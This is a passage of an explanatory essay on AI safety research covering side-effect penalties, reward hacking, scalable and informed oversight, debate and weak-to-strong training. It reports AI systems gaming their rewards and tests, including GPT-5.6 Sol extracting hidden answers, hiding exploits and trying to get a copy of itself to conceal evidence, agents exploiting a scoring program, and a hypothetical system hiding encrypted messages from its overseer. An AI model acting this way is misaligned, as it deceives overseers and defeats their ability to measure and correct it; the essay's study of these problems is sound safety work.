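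Comparing with inaction made the agent leave the sushi alone but caused a problem in another environment, where the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a change and the agent keeps losing points for it. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment instead of from the start, a method from Alexander Turner's work. This method can still miss side effects. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so the baseline is a crash and the driver isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

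Their best combinations did well in all three environments, but they chose β by trying several values and keeping the one with the best hidden performance score. A designer with access to that score would not need a penalty.

The other main method is attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. The idea is that breaking a factory's equipment gets in the way of almost anything that anybody might want to do there, including whatever the designer should have asked for. So the agent receives a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random, and pays a penalty for changing its ability to achieve them:

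penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Here Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The designer divides the total by a scaling factor, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the task reward.

The vertical bars mean that the measure penalises gains in ability as much as losses. This matters when an agent has an off switch. An agent that hides from its operators keeps its ability to pursue every goal, which it would lose if they switched it off, so a penalty on losses alone would let it hide. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, some versions that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while the corresponding versions that penalised all change did not.

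Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random goals, but five were enough in the box environment. If the abilities to reach different goals were unrelated, they would have needed an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble "don't trap the box". The simplest version of their method failed the off-switch test because it compared acting with waiting for only one step. After that step, the agent could still disable the switch, so the comparison showed hardly any difference.

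All these worlds were tiny. Computing relative reachability exactly requires a value for every pair of states, or a million values for a world of a thousand states, and Krakovna and colleagues say this is intractable beyond gridworlds. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. Some levels have billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas. A separate score, which the agent never receives, measures how much it has disturbed the green cells.

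*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in the game SafeLife, using a single auxiliary goal that a small neural network generated from random exploration. In levels where new cells keep appearing, AUP agents earned 111% of the reward of ordinary agents and caused 39% of the side effects. On another task AUP removed only about a quarter of the side effects, and on a third it reduced reward somewhat. In two of the levels where nothing moved by itself, a plain penalty on distance from the starting state caused less damage than AUP but reduced reward somewhat. In the changing levels, the same penalty usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward, which is roughly what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would predict.

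These are the most encouraging results for an impact penalty, but they have two limits. Turner and colleagues mostly tested the agents on levels the agents had already trained on, and when they raised λ far enough, the agents stopped moving. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also studied side effects beyond gridworlds, but it too used SafeLife, a bigger game that is still very different from a real office.

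### Six causes of reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the objective as written while defeating its intent. It differs from a side effect, such as a robot breaking a vase while delivering a box, because the intended task doesn't get done. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes and clean nothing. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it may make messes to clean them up. Amodei and colleagues also imagine an agent that finds a buffer overflow in its reward function, a bug that lets a program write data outside the memory set aside for it. An RL algorithm cannot distinguish such an exploit from doing the task as intended.

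"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six causes of reward hacking. One is that goals are only partly observable. The designer wants a clean office, but the robot can check this only through a camera. There is always some reward based on actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, such as one that keeps track of dirt the robot has stopped looking at, but it is often too complicated to use in practice.

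Another cause is that some goals are too abstract to specify directly. Nobody can write a formula for "tidy", so a designer may train a neural network to judge tidiness, and such networks sometimes give absurdly high scores to strange inputs. A real case followed within a year, when Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong using a reward that a network had learned from human judgements. Turner and colleagues cite this agent as one that exploited its reward predictor by hitting the ball back and forth indefinitely.

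Goodhart's law, from economics, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. A designer who notices that robots use more bleach when they clean more offices might reward bleach use, and a robot can then score well by pouring bleach down the drain. A feedback loop is a special case in which the measure reinforces itself. If an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, people click on them more, so an advert that was briefly popular by luck can become permanently dominant.

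The last two causes are system complexity and environmental embedding. Complicated systems have more bugs, and a more capable agent has more ways to reach them. In Super Mario, for example, it is possible to run arbitrary code from inside the game. Environmental embedding means that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough control over its environment could tamper with it. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Amodei and colleagues think environmental embedding is particularly hard to deal with.

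The six sources overlap. For example, the robot that shuts its eyes illustrates Goodhart's law and partial observation equally well. Taylor and colleagues instead trace the entire problem to one source, the failure to specify goals about the environment rather than about sensor readings. This fits the robot that shuts its eyes but not the one that makes messes to clean up, because that robot actually changes the office in the way its objective rewards.

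A mathematical result also gives reason to doubt that designers can avoid the problem by choosing measures more carefully. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) calls two reward functions "unhackable" if a change of policy that raises one can never lower the other. It proves that when the agent may use any policy, including those that choose at random, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Since a constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn from, every useful but imperfect measure ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The theorem does not show that training will find such policies, and unhackable pairs of rewards do exist when the agent has only a limited set of policies to choose from.

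### Remedies and their limits

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed ten possible defences and expected none of them to solve the problem completely. The most ambitious is an adversarial reward function. Normally the reward function stays fixed while the agent searches for weaknesses in it. They proposed making the reward function an agent too, so that it could search for situations that the first agent rates highly and people rate poorly. If a cleaning robot hid dirt under a rug, for example, the reward agent would try to find it. This works only if the reward agent is more powerful, in what they call a somewhat subtle sense, than the agent it checks. Designers would have to maintain that advantage as systems improve.

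Capping the reward is much simpler. If a perfectly clean office earns 100 points and a software bug could produce a million, a cap of 100 removes the incentive to look for the bug. But the cap doesn't stop a robot from shutting its eyes, reporting a perfectly clean office and collecting its 100 points. The designer may also have to cap the total, because an agent can collect a modest reward repeatedly.

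Using several rewards at once makes cheating harder. Suppose a robot's score is the lowest of three measures: a camera's count of messes, a dust sensor's reading and a rating from the people in the office. Shutting its eyes would improve only the camera's count, so the robot's score wouldn't rise, but sweeping everything under the rug would improve all three. Amodei and colleagues note that the method is limited because some bad behaviour may affect every reward in the same direction.

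A trip wire is a weakness that engineers deliberately leave in the system and monitor. If the agent exploits it, they know that something is wrong and stop the agent. A trip wire detects reward hacking without preventing it, and a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it and exploit a less obvious weakness.

### From a boat race to GPT-5.6 Sol

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), six months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

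Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. It roughly did for human players, who try to finish. DeepMind (2020) explains the failure in terms of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping is safe if the rewards follow a "potential", a value attached to each position, so that the agent gains reward by moving to a higher value and loses the same amount by moving back. Going in a circle then yields no net reward. In CoastRunners, however, the agent could score from the targets on every lap of the lagoon.

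Leike and colleagues rebuilt the boat race as a gridworld in 2017. In another of their gridworlds, an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. Both of the agents they tested went back and forth on the race track, and both used the bucket. Leike and colleagues raise the objection that the agent has no information that the bucket is cheating, when it might have been a clever way of turning on a sprinkler. They answer that real designers make mistakes like this too, so an agent ought to pursue what the designer intended and not only the objective as written. They also give a reason to treat wrong objectives as more urgent than clumsiness or fragility. An agent that overcomes those weaknesses gets more reward, so training tends to correct them, but it has no similar tendency to correct a faulty reward.

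These were still games, where the cheating was harmless and easy to see. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, encountered the problem when it tried to measure OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

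METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In other tasks, it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to expose the tests its final answer would have to pass.

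A small example shows why the scoring of such runs matters so much. Suppose a model passes seven of ten day-long tasks, four of them by cheating. If those four count as successes, it passes 70%, and its time horizon is longer than a day. If they count as failures, it passes 30% and its horizon is shorter. If the testers throw them out, it passes three of six and its horizon is about a day. METR's real figures vary even more:

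| How METR treats cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

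This resembles the reward hacking described in 2016, but it is not direct evidence of it, because METR was testing the model, not training it, and the model received no reward for passing. The most likely explanation is that training on automatically marked tasks taught the model to satisfy the marker by any available means. METR did not test that explanation, and it says that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The measurement shows that the behaviour is common in a leading model, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause.

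METR found some comfort in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had caught incidents of misconduct through monitoring and shared them, so METR thought more worrying tendencies would probably have come to light too. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, which is more reason for caution about the praise than about the report of cheating.) But the incidents included the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR adds that it might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. Monitoring a real system therefore has the same weakness as the trip wire.

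### Why the two problems parted

Reward hacking became central to work on current models largely because developers encounter it in ordinary training. They train models on tasks that a program can grade, such as making a piece of code pass its tests, and a model can score well on such tasks without doing what the developer intended. The developer often finds out, because the code passes its tests but does not work. Customers will not pay for such code, and evaluators cannot measure a model that games their tests, so people with no interest in superintelligence also have reasons to work on the problem.

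A general penalty for side effects does not fit so naturally into a developer's work. Somebody must define what it would mean for the system to do nothing, predict what would happen in that case, and decide which changes count. In a gridworld, the researchers know all of this because they built the world. For an AI model that works on a company's computers, there is no complete list of states to compare, and nobody has written the hidden performance function. Krakovna and colleagues considered using human feedback to teach an agent which effects to avoid, but doubted that it would generalise well enough. Current models learn a good deal from human feedback, which at least reduces the need for a penalty that works without it.

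Harmful side effects are still a problem. Krakovna and colleagues' example of an agent that deletes files unnecessarily while removing a computer virus is more realistic in 2026 than it was in 2018. But the idea of a single penalty meant to protect everything the designer forgot to mention has mostly stayed in toy environments.

Work on that idea continues in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which extends AUP to allow any scoring function in place of Q-values. It also adjusts λ while the system is running, using statistical methods that guarantee a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This could let the method work outside small worlds and remove the need to guess λ in advance. But somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, and a general penalty was originally meant to spare designers from listing them.

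## Scalable oversight: when the true objective is too costly to check

A user who spends a few hours opening cupboards and lifting rugs can tell whether a robot has cleaned an office properly. Nobody has time to do that after each of the thousands of runs that training may need. Amodei and colleagues call this problem scalable oversight: the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, but evaluating it often costs too much. (The abstract of their paper says "scalable supervision", but later researchers took up the name used in the body.)

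Training therefore has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy when they see the office or whether the floor has any visible dirt. A glance would miss the broken vase behind the sofa and the rubbish under the rug, which a careful inspection would find. Relying on quick checks makes side effects and reward hacking worse, even when the designer could have recognised them.

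### Learning from a reward that is mostly hidden

The main proposal in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is semi-supervised RL, an idea that Amodei and colleagues took largely from an informal essay by one of them. The system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its episodes (complete runs of the task), but the designer judges it by its reward on all of them. It therefore has to do well even in episodes where it doesn't see its reward.

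Amodei and colleagues' simplest experiment uses a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and provides the reward on a random 10% of episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, the system receives about 100 rewards. The baseline is an ordinary RL algorithm that learns from those 100 episodes and ignores the other 900, which they expect to be very slow. The aim is to learn almost as fast as if every episode had come with a reward. This is possible in principle because the system still observes what it did in the other 900 episodes and what happened next.

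The cleaning robot shows how those 900 episodes can help. Suppose an inspector examines 100 of the 1,000 episodes, and the user says the room looks clean after 60 of those 100. The inspector agrees with the user in 54 cases, but in the other six she finds rubbish that the robot swept under the rug. The robot can use the user's remark as a proxy for the inspection and also learn when the proxy fails, because it has a record of when it used the rug. If the uninspected episodes are similar, the user will approve of about 540 of them, and the robot can discount the 54 or so in which it hid something. It then has a reasonable estimate of the reward for every episode. Later it may learn to predict the user's remark by checking for visible dirt, which takes even less effort.

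Amodei and colleagues hope that this arrangement will encourage openness. A robot that depends on easily obtained feedback has a reason to keep that feedback accurate, and hiding a mess under the rug makes the user's reaction useless as a guide to the real reward. But this works only if the inspections are reliable. If the inspector never looks under the rug, the robot learns that hiding rubbish is as good as removing it. A random 10% sample of episodes also has a 90% chance of missing a trick that appears only once. But if the trick increases reward, training will make it more common, so an inspector who keeps checking will probably find it eventually.

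The agent could also choose which rewards to see, and Amodei and colleagues consider this version, called active learning, the most interesting. An agent playing Space Invaders without a visible score might ask how many points it got on the frame where an enemy ship blew up, then ask about a bigger ship. A few such questions might reveal most of the scoring system. In another version, the score stays on the screen but the agent can alter the display without altering the real score, which would test whether it has learned when to stop trusting a proxy.

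Distant supervision is one of two further approaches that reduce the number of separate judgements people have to make. People supply facts about a system's decisions as a whole, or rough hints about individual ones. For example, they might specify that sentences in a language task contain at least one noun on average, or write a rule that labels thousands of examples, some of them wrongly. These methods mostly assume that each example is independent, but an agent's actions affect what it encounters next.

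In hierarchical RL, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions, such as cleaning the kitchen first, and delegates the details to sub-agents, which may delegate further. Each agent rewards the ones below it, so a person needs to reward only the top one, and only occasionally. Amodei and colleagues add in a footnote that a sub-agent might not serve the real goals of the agent above it. Each agent would then face the same oversight problem with the agents below it.

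"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also says that semi-supervised RL would probably be useful apart from its relevance to safety. That broader usefulness would have counted against it under MIRI's 2014 criteria.

### How a simpler system can fool its overseer

Semi-supervised RL assumes that someone who checks a system's behavior carefully enough will judge it correctly, an assumption that MIRI's machine-learning agenda does not make. The agenda's version of the problem, informed oversight, is how to train a system to act in ways that its overseer can assess accurately. Taylor and colleagues explain that feedback may be easy to obtain in this case, and that the problem is difficult because the system is complex and might deceive its overseer.

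A more intelligent overseer does not necessarily solve the problem. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that is trained on human novels and then has to write original ones. Even if it is much less intelligent than the person judging its work, it may plagiarize without being caught, for instance by rewording an existing book so that a text search finds no match. The judge would see the copying if she had both books in front of her, but she doesn't know which book the system copied.

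In another example, a system that draws cats could hide a message to an accomplice in its pictures. A digital picture stores the brightness of each point as a number, and the system could use the last binary digit of each number for its message without visibly changing the picture. These digits are random in an honest picture, and they also look random in the dishonest one if the system encrypts its message with the accomplice's public key, which anyone can use to lock a message but not to unlock it. The overseer cannot tell the pictures apart, however clever she is and even if she knows where to look. Arbital's wiki page *Informed oversight* explains that she therefore has to give both pictures the same score, so she either fails to reward the honest picture or rewards the one with the message.

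Christiano suggested training the system to produce a report along with each action, to help the overseer evaluate the action. If the system writes a novel, the report might list the books it copied from or alluded to. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers a version in which the system maximises the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the report is. He points out that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the rating.

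Suppose an original story earns 6 points, an undetected copy earns 9 and a detected copy earns nothing, while an informative report adds 2. An original story with an honest report then earns 8, and a copy with an honest report earns only 2. The system does best by copying and submitting an empty report, which earns 9. Raising the report bonus to 4 would put the original story with an honest report ahead, at 10 points. But according to a comment on the Arbital page, a large bonus will lead the system to choose actions because they are easy to say a lot about.

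Reports also suit some tasks better than others. A system that fills in part of a Sudoku can prove that its numbers are right by showing the complete solution. No comparably short proof could show that the cat picture is good, though a decoded message would show that it is bad. Taylor and colleagues admit they do not know what form a report should take in general. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not hidden messages, and a report designed to expose either would not cover an offence that nobody had thought of.

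### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017, a year after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Christiano, Leike and Amodei published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which described a method for training agents on very little human feedback. The team wanted agents to learn tasks that people can recognise when they see them done but cannot easily demonstrate or describe in a formula. Having a person supply every reward was impractical because the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

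Their solution has three processes that run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and ordinary RL trains it to earn more of a predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and says which clip is better.
3. Supervised learning adjusts a neural network, the reward predictor, until its predictions fit the person's choices.

To connect rewards with choices, the method adds up the predicted reward over each clip, giving totals R₁ and R₂, and assumes that

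probability that the person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses the first clip is about 73%. If she chooses the second, training narrows or reverses the difference between the totals. Because people also make careless mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained several reward predictors and asked people about the clips of the agent's behavior on which the predictors disagreed most. This is a crude form of the active learning that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed in 2016, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

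On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with only 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents that received the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons generated automatically from the true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on that reward directly, perhaps because the predictor also assigned reward to behaviour that usually led to it. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents learned a good deal on most games but never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game were confusing to watch.

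The method also taught behaviour for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) says researchers spent two hours writing their own reward function for a backflip, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. The abstract of the conference version puts the figure at about 0.1%. This feedback was much sparser than in the test proposed in 2016, where the system would have seen its reward on 10% of episodes.

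The timing of the feedback also mattered. The Pong agent that kept a rally going forever had a predictor trained only on comparisons from the start of training. As the agent's behaviour changed, it reached situations that those comparisons did not cover and exploited the predictor's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

### From expensive feedback to answers that people cannot judge

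For tasks like these, cost was no longer the main obstacle. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 comparisons required about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They said that reducing the cost of feedback further was already bringing diminishing returns. But people could judge these tasks from a two-second clip, so the results gave little indication of how the method would perform on work that takes an expert days to assess.

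Language models, which are neural networks that produce text, soon made that question more pressing. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, according to Filan. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers instead of video clips, a reward predictor learns from their choices, and RL trains the model to produce answers that the predictor rates highly. Developers still use human feedback where a program cannot grade the result, as in creative writing or the design of experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that training in these areas relies substantially on labels from human experts or ratings from other models. The paper adds that developers typically collect the human labels in advance because labels are expensive, although the Pong result had shown the risk of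 doing so.

Someone comparing two answers about medicine or law may not know which is right, and more time may not help. The meaning of "scalable oversight" changed to reflect this problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both the 2016 problem, how to make good use of limited human oversight, and a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, who were concerned with systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* and *The Oversight Game* (2025) both attribute the newer problem, how to supervise systems whose abilities may exceed the evaluator's, to the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. That is a generous reading, because the section in the 2016 paper is about an inspection that is reliable but takes too long.

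Researchers kept the name "scalable oversight" from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" but came to work on a problem more like MIRI's informed oversight. In describing MIRI's problem, Taylor and colleagues wanted to show that even an overseer cleverer than the system could fail, whereas Bowman and colleagues, working on the newer one, assumed that the overseer might be less capable than the system. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda built around learned rewards, cites both 2016 documents. It proposes using models trained on human preferences to help give feedback to other models, which can then help with harder tasks.

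Amplification is another way of strengthening the overseer. Christiano (2017) outlined an early version in slides from January of that year. An expert trains a weak agent, then works with it, taking longer to reach better decisions. Those decisions are used to train the next agent, and the cycle repeats. This makes progress only if the expert and the agent together do better than the agent alone. The slides also list semi-supervised learning among the problems still to be solved. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the version published in 2018 as producing the training signal for a hard question by combining the answers to easier ones. To judge a plan for a bridge, for example, a person might ask assistants separately about the load, the soil and the steel.

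In debate, also from 2018, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Suppose the question is whether a 200-page lease allows subletting. One model cites a clause that permits it, and the other cites a later clause that overrides the first. The judge then has to read only those two clauses rather than the whole lease.

*The Oversight Game* summarises the theoretical result behind the proposal, which is that a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play optimally. PSPACE is a class of problems that need limited memory but may take an extremely long time to solve directly. Real debaters do not play optimally. The method also assumes that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes. A dishonest debater may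 be able to construct an argument too tangled for the judge to refute.

Breaking up a problem doesn't always make it easier to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that current methods assume a person can judge each part clearly and correctly. But to assess a new AI system, people might have to decide how much an experiment on a different model reveals about whether the new one is secretly working against its developers. Experts could disagree about that as much as about the overall assessment. Decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

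### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that in several experiments, with human and model judges, debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors under consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

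This comparison favours debate in two ways. Forcing a consultant to defend answers it would not have chosen makes consultancy look worse than it otherwise would. In some experiments, the judge also could not see the passage containing the answer, so a debater could help just by quoting it. Debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves.

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. In their version, a stronger model proposes a solution and argues for it, an equally capable critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution, and no model has to argue against its own assessment. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. The scores below give equal weight to the judge's accuracy on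 correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. The percentages are the share of problems each model solves by itself.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change in the judge's score, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 |
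| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance, and the first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the pattern, because the first and third pairs have almost the same gap but very different results. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved and failed for the other two. Because they tested only five pairs, they treat this as a hypothesis.

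Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. Accepting a wrong solution is the more dangerous mistake in training because it rewards bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The experiment is good evidence that a critic can help a weaker judge on problems with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence about the problems that motivated debate, where no program can check the answer and the judge may be a person.

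Oversight becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points lower can expect to score about one point in eleven games. They studied four games between an overseer and a stronger system and fitted curves to the results. They then used the curves to estimate how well oversight would work in a chain, where each trusted model oversees a stronger one that then becomes trusted. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, estimated success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the hidden-role game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These estimates depend on the fitted curves and the games chosen, but even the best of these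 rates, about one in two, would be alarming in a method for supervising dangerous systems.

Another group of experiments uses a weak model to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people and the strong model for a future system that surpasses them, as Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* explains. The usual measure is

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

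where the best possible score is what the student reaches with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80% and the student reaches 65%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 0.97.

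The second number probably overstates how close the agents came to a solution. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, and they found ways to exploit it, a form of reward hacking. On mathematics problems, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without learning anything from the weak teacher.

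A weak model may be more useful as a critic than as a teacher. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that criticism from weaker models improved stronger ones on tests of reasoning and alignment. A critic does not need to know the whole answer, because a helpful comment can let the stronger model make better use of what it already knows.

Most of these recent experiments use models as judges, and results with people give some reason for caution. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. A well-designed combination could still do better, but an AI assistant doesn't automatically make a human reviewer a stronger overseer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank debate and its rivals for use with commercial agents.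 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

That paper also identifies a gap close to the original problem of 2016. AI systems now produce large volumes of code and experiments, and the paper reports no known research on how people could oversee output on that scale. A person might be able to judge any one of those experiments but not have time to read most of them.

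### Human approval as a proxy

The main objection to this approach is that it replaces one proxy with another. A designer who cannot write down what she wants instead trains the system on human approval, which depends on what looks good to people. OpenAI's 2017 post describes an example. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Because the evaluators honestly judged what they saw, their feedback reinforced this misleading behavior.

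OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. Better information will often help in this way, but somebody first has to notice that evaluators are being fooled. A false claim in a long technical argument is harder to catch than a misplaced robot hand, which anybody can view from another angle. A more capable system can also produce errors that are harder to find.

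One reply is that the alternatives are proxies too. The boat in CoastRunners went in circles because it was following a score that programmers had written, and no human evaluator who wanted it to finish the race would have kept approving of that. When people can recognise the behaviour they want, their approval is often a better guide than a formula, as the backflip showed. The objection is strongest when people cannot recognise good work, but in those cases it applies to hand-written objectives as well.

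Supporters of debate and amplification propose instead to improve the judgement before training on it. A critic who says that the hand is nowhere near the object gives the evaluator something to check. But the critic is usually another model, and a judge who believes it without checking replaces one source of error with another. The judges that Elasky and colleagues studied gained nothing when they treated criticism as testimony.

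An overseer could also look at how a system reached its answer, as well as the answer itself. This would be ideal for the plagiarised novel, because the overseer could see the copying even if it left no trace in the text. Taylor and colleagues considered transparency research a good first step, though they thought it had not yet dealt with systems capable of manipulating their overseers. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

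Researchers on AI "control" assume that approval may fail. They design protocols to limit the damage even if a model is deliberately trying to get around them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that people are now applying such techniques to agents as they run. Nobody has yet shown, with a full argument for a real system, that these techniques make a powerful and possibly misaligned model safe to deploy.

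## Faults in learning: unsafe exploration and distributional shift

The last two problems that Amodei and colleagues describe arise when the objective is right but the system has not learned enough. In unsafe exploration, the system does damage while trying things out. In distributional shift, it works in conditions unlike those it learned in.

### Learning by trial when trials do damage

Exploration means taking actions that do not look best given what an agent knows but help it learn about its environment. The program in the corridor of five squares explored by moving at random, and a bad move wasted only a little time, but a robot helicopter that tries a bad move may hit the ground.

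Common methods of exploration ignore this difference. In epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. Suppose ε is 5% and one of ten possible actions would wreck the machine. The chance that a random choice wrecks it is only 0.5% at each step, but more than 99% over 1,000 steps. Another method, R-max, treats untried actions as highly rewarding, so the agent seeks them out, even dangerous ones such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues add that an agent exploring by one consistent plan could do even more harm than one moving at random. For example, a helicopter that keeps flying low to test the idea is more likely to hit trees than one that makes random movements.

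A little prior knowledge can prevent a lot of unsafe exploration. Someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. In 2016 engineers often supplied such knowledge by hand, for example by overriding a helicopter's learned policy to make it climb whenever it came too close to the ground. That works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent running a power grid.

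### Six routes to safer exploration

Amodei and colleagues considered safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of their five problems, and they sorted the existing research into six general routes.

Risk-sensitive criteria change what the agent maximises. Suppose one way of mopping always scores 10, while another scores 12 in 99% of runs and −100 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 10.88, but an agent that maximises its worst possible score will choose the first. Other criteria penalise variance or limit the probability of a very bad result. In 2016 nobody had tested these methods with deep neural networks. They also need an estimate of the risk, and an agent that has never tried the second way of mopping has no data showing that it can score −100.

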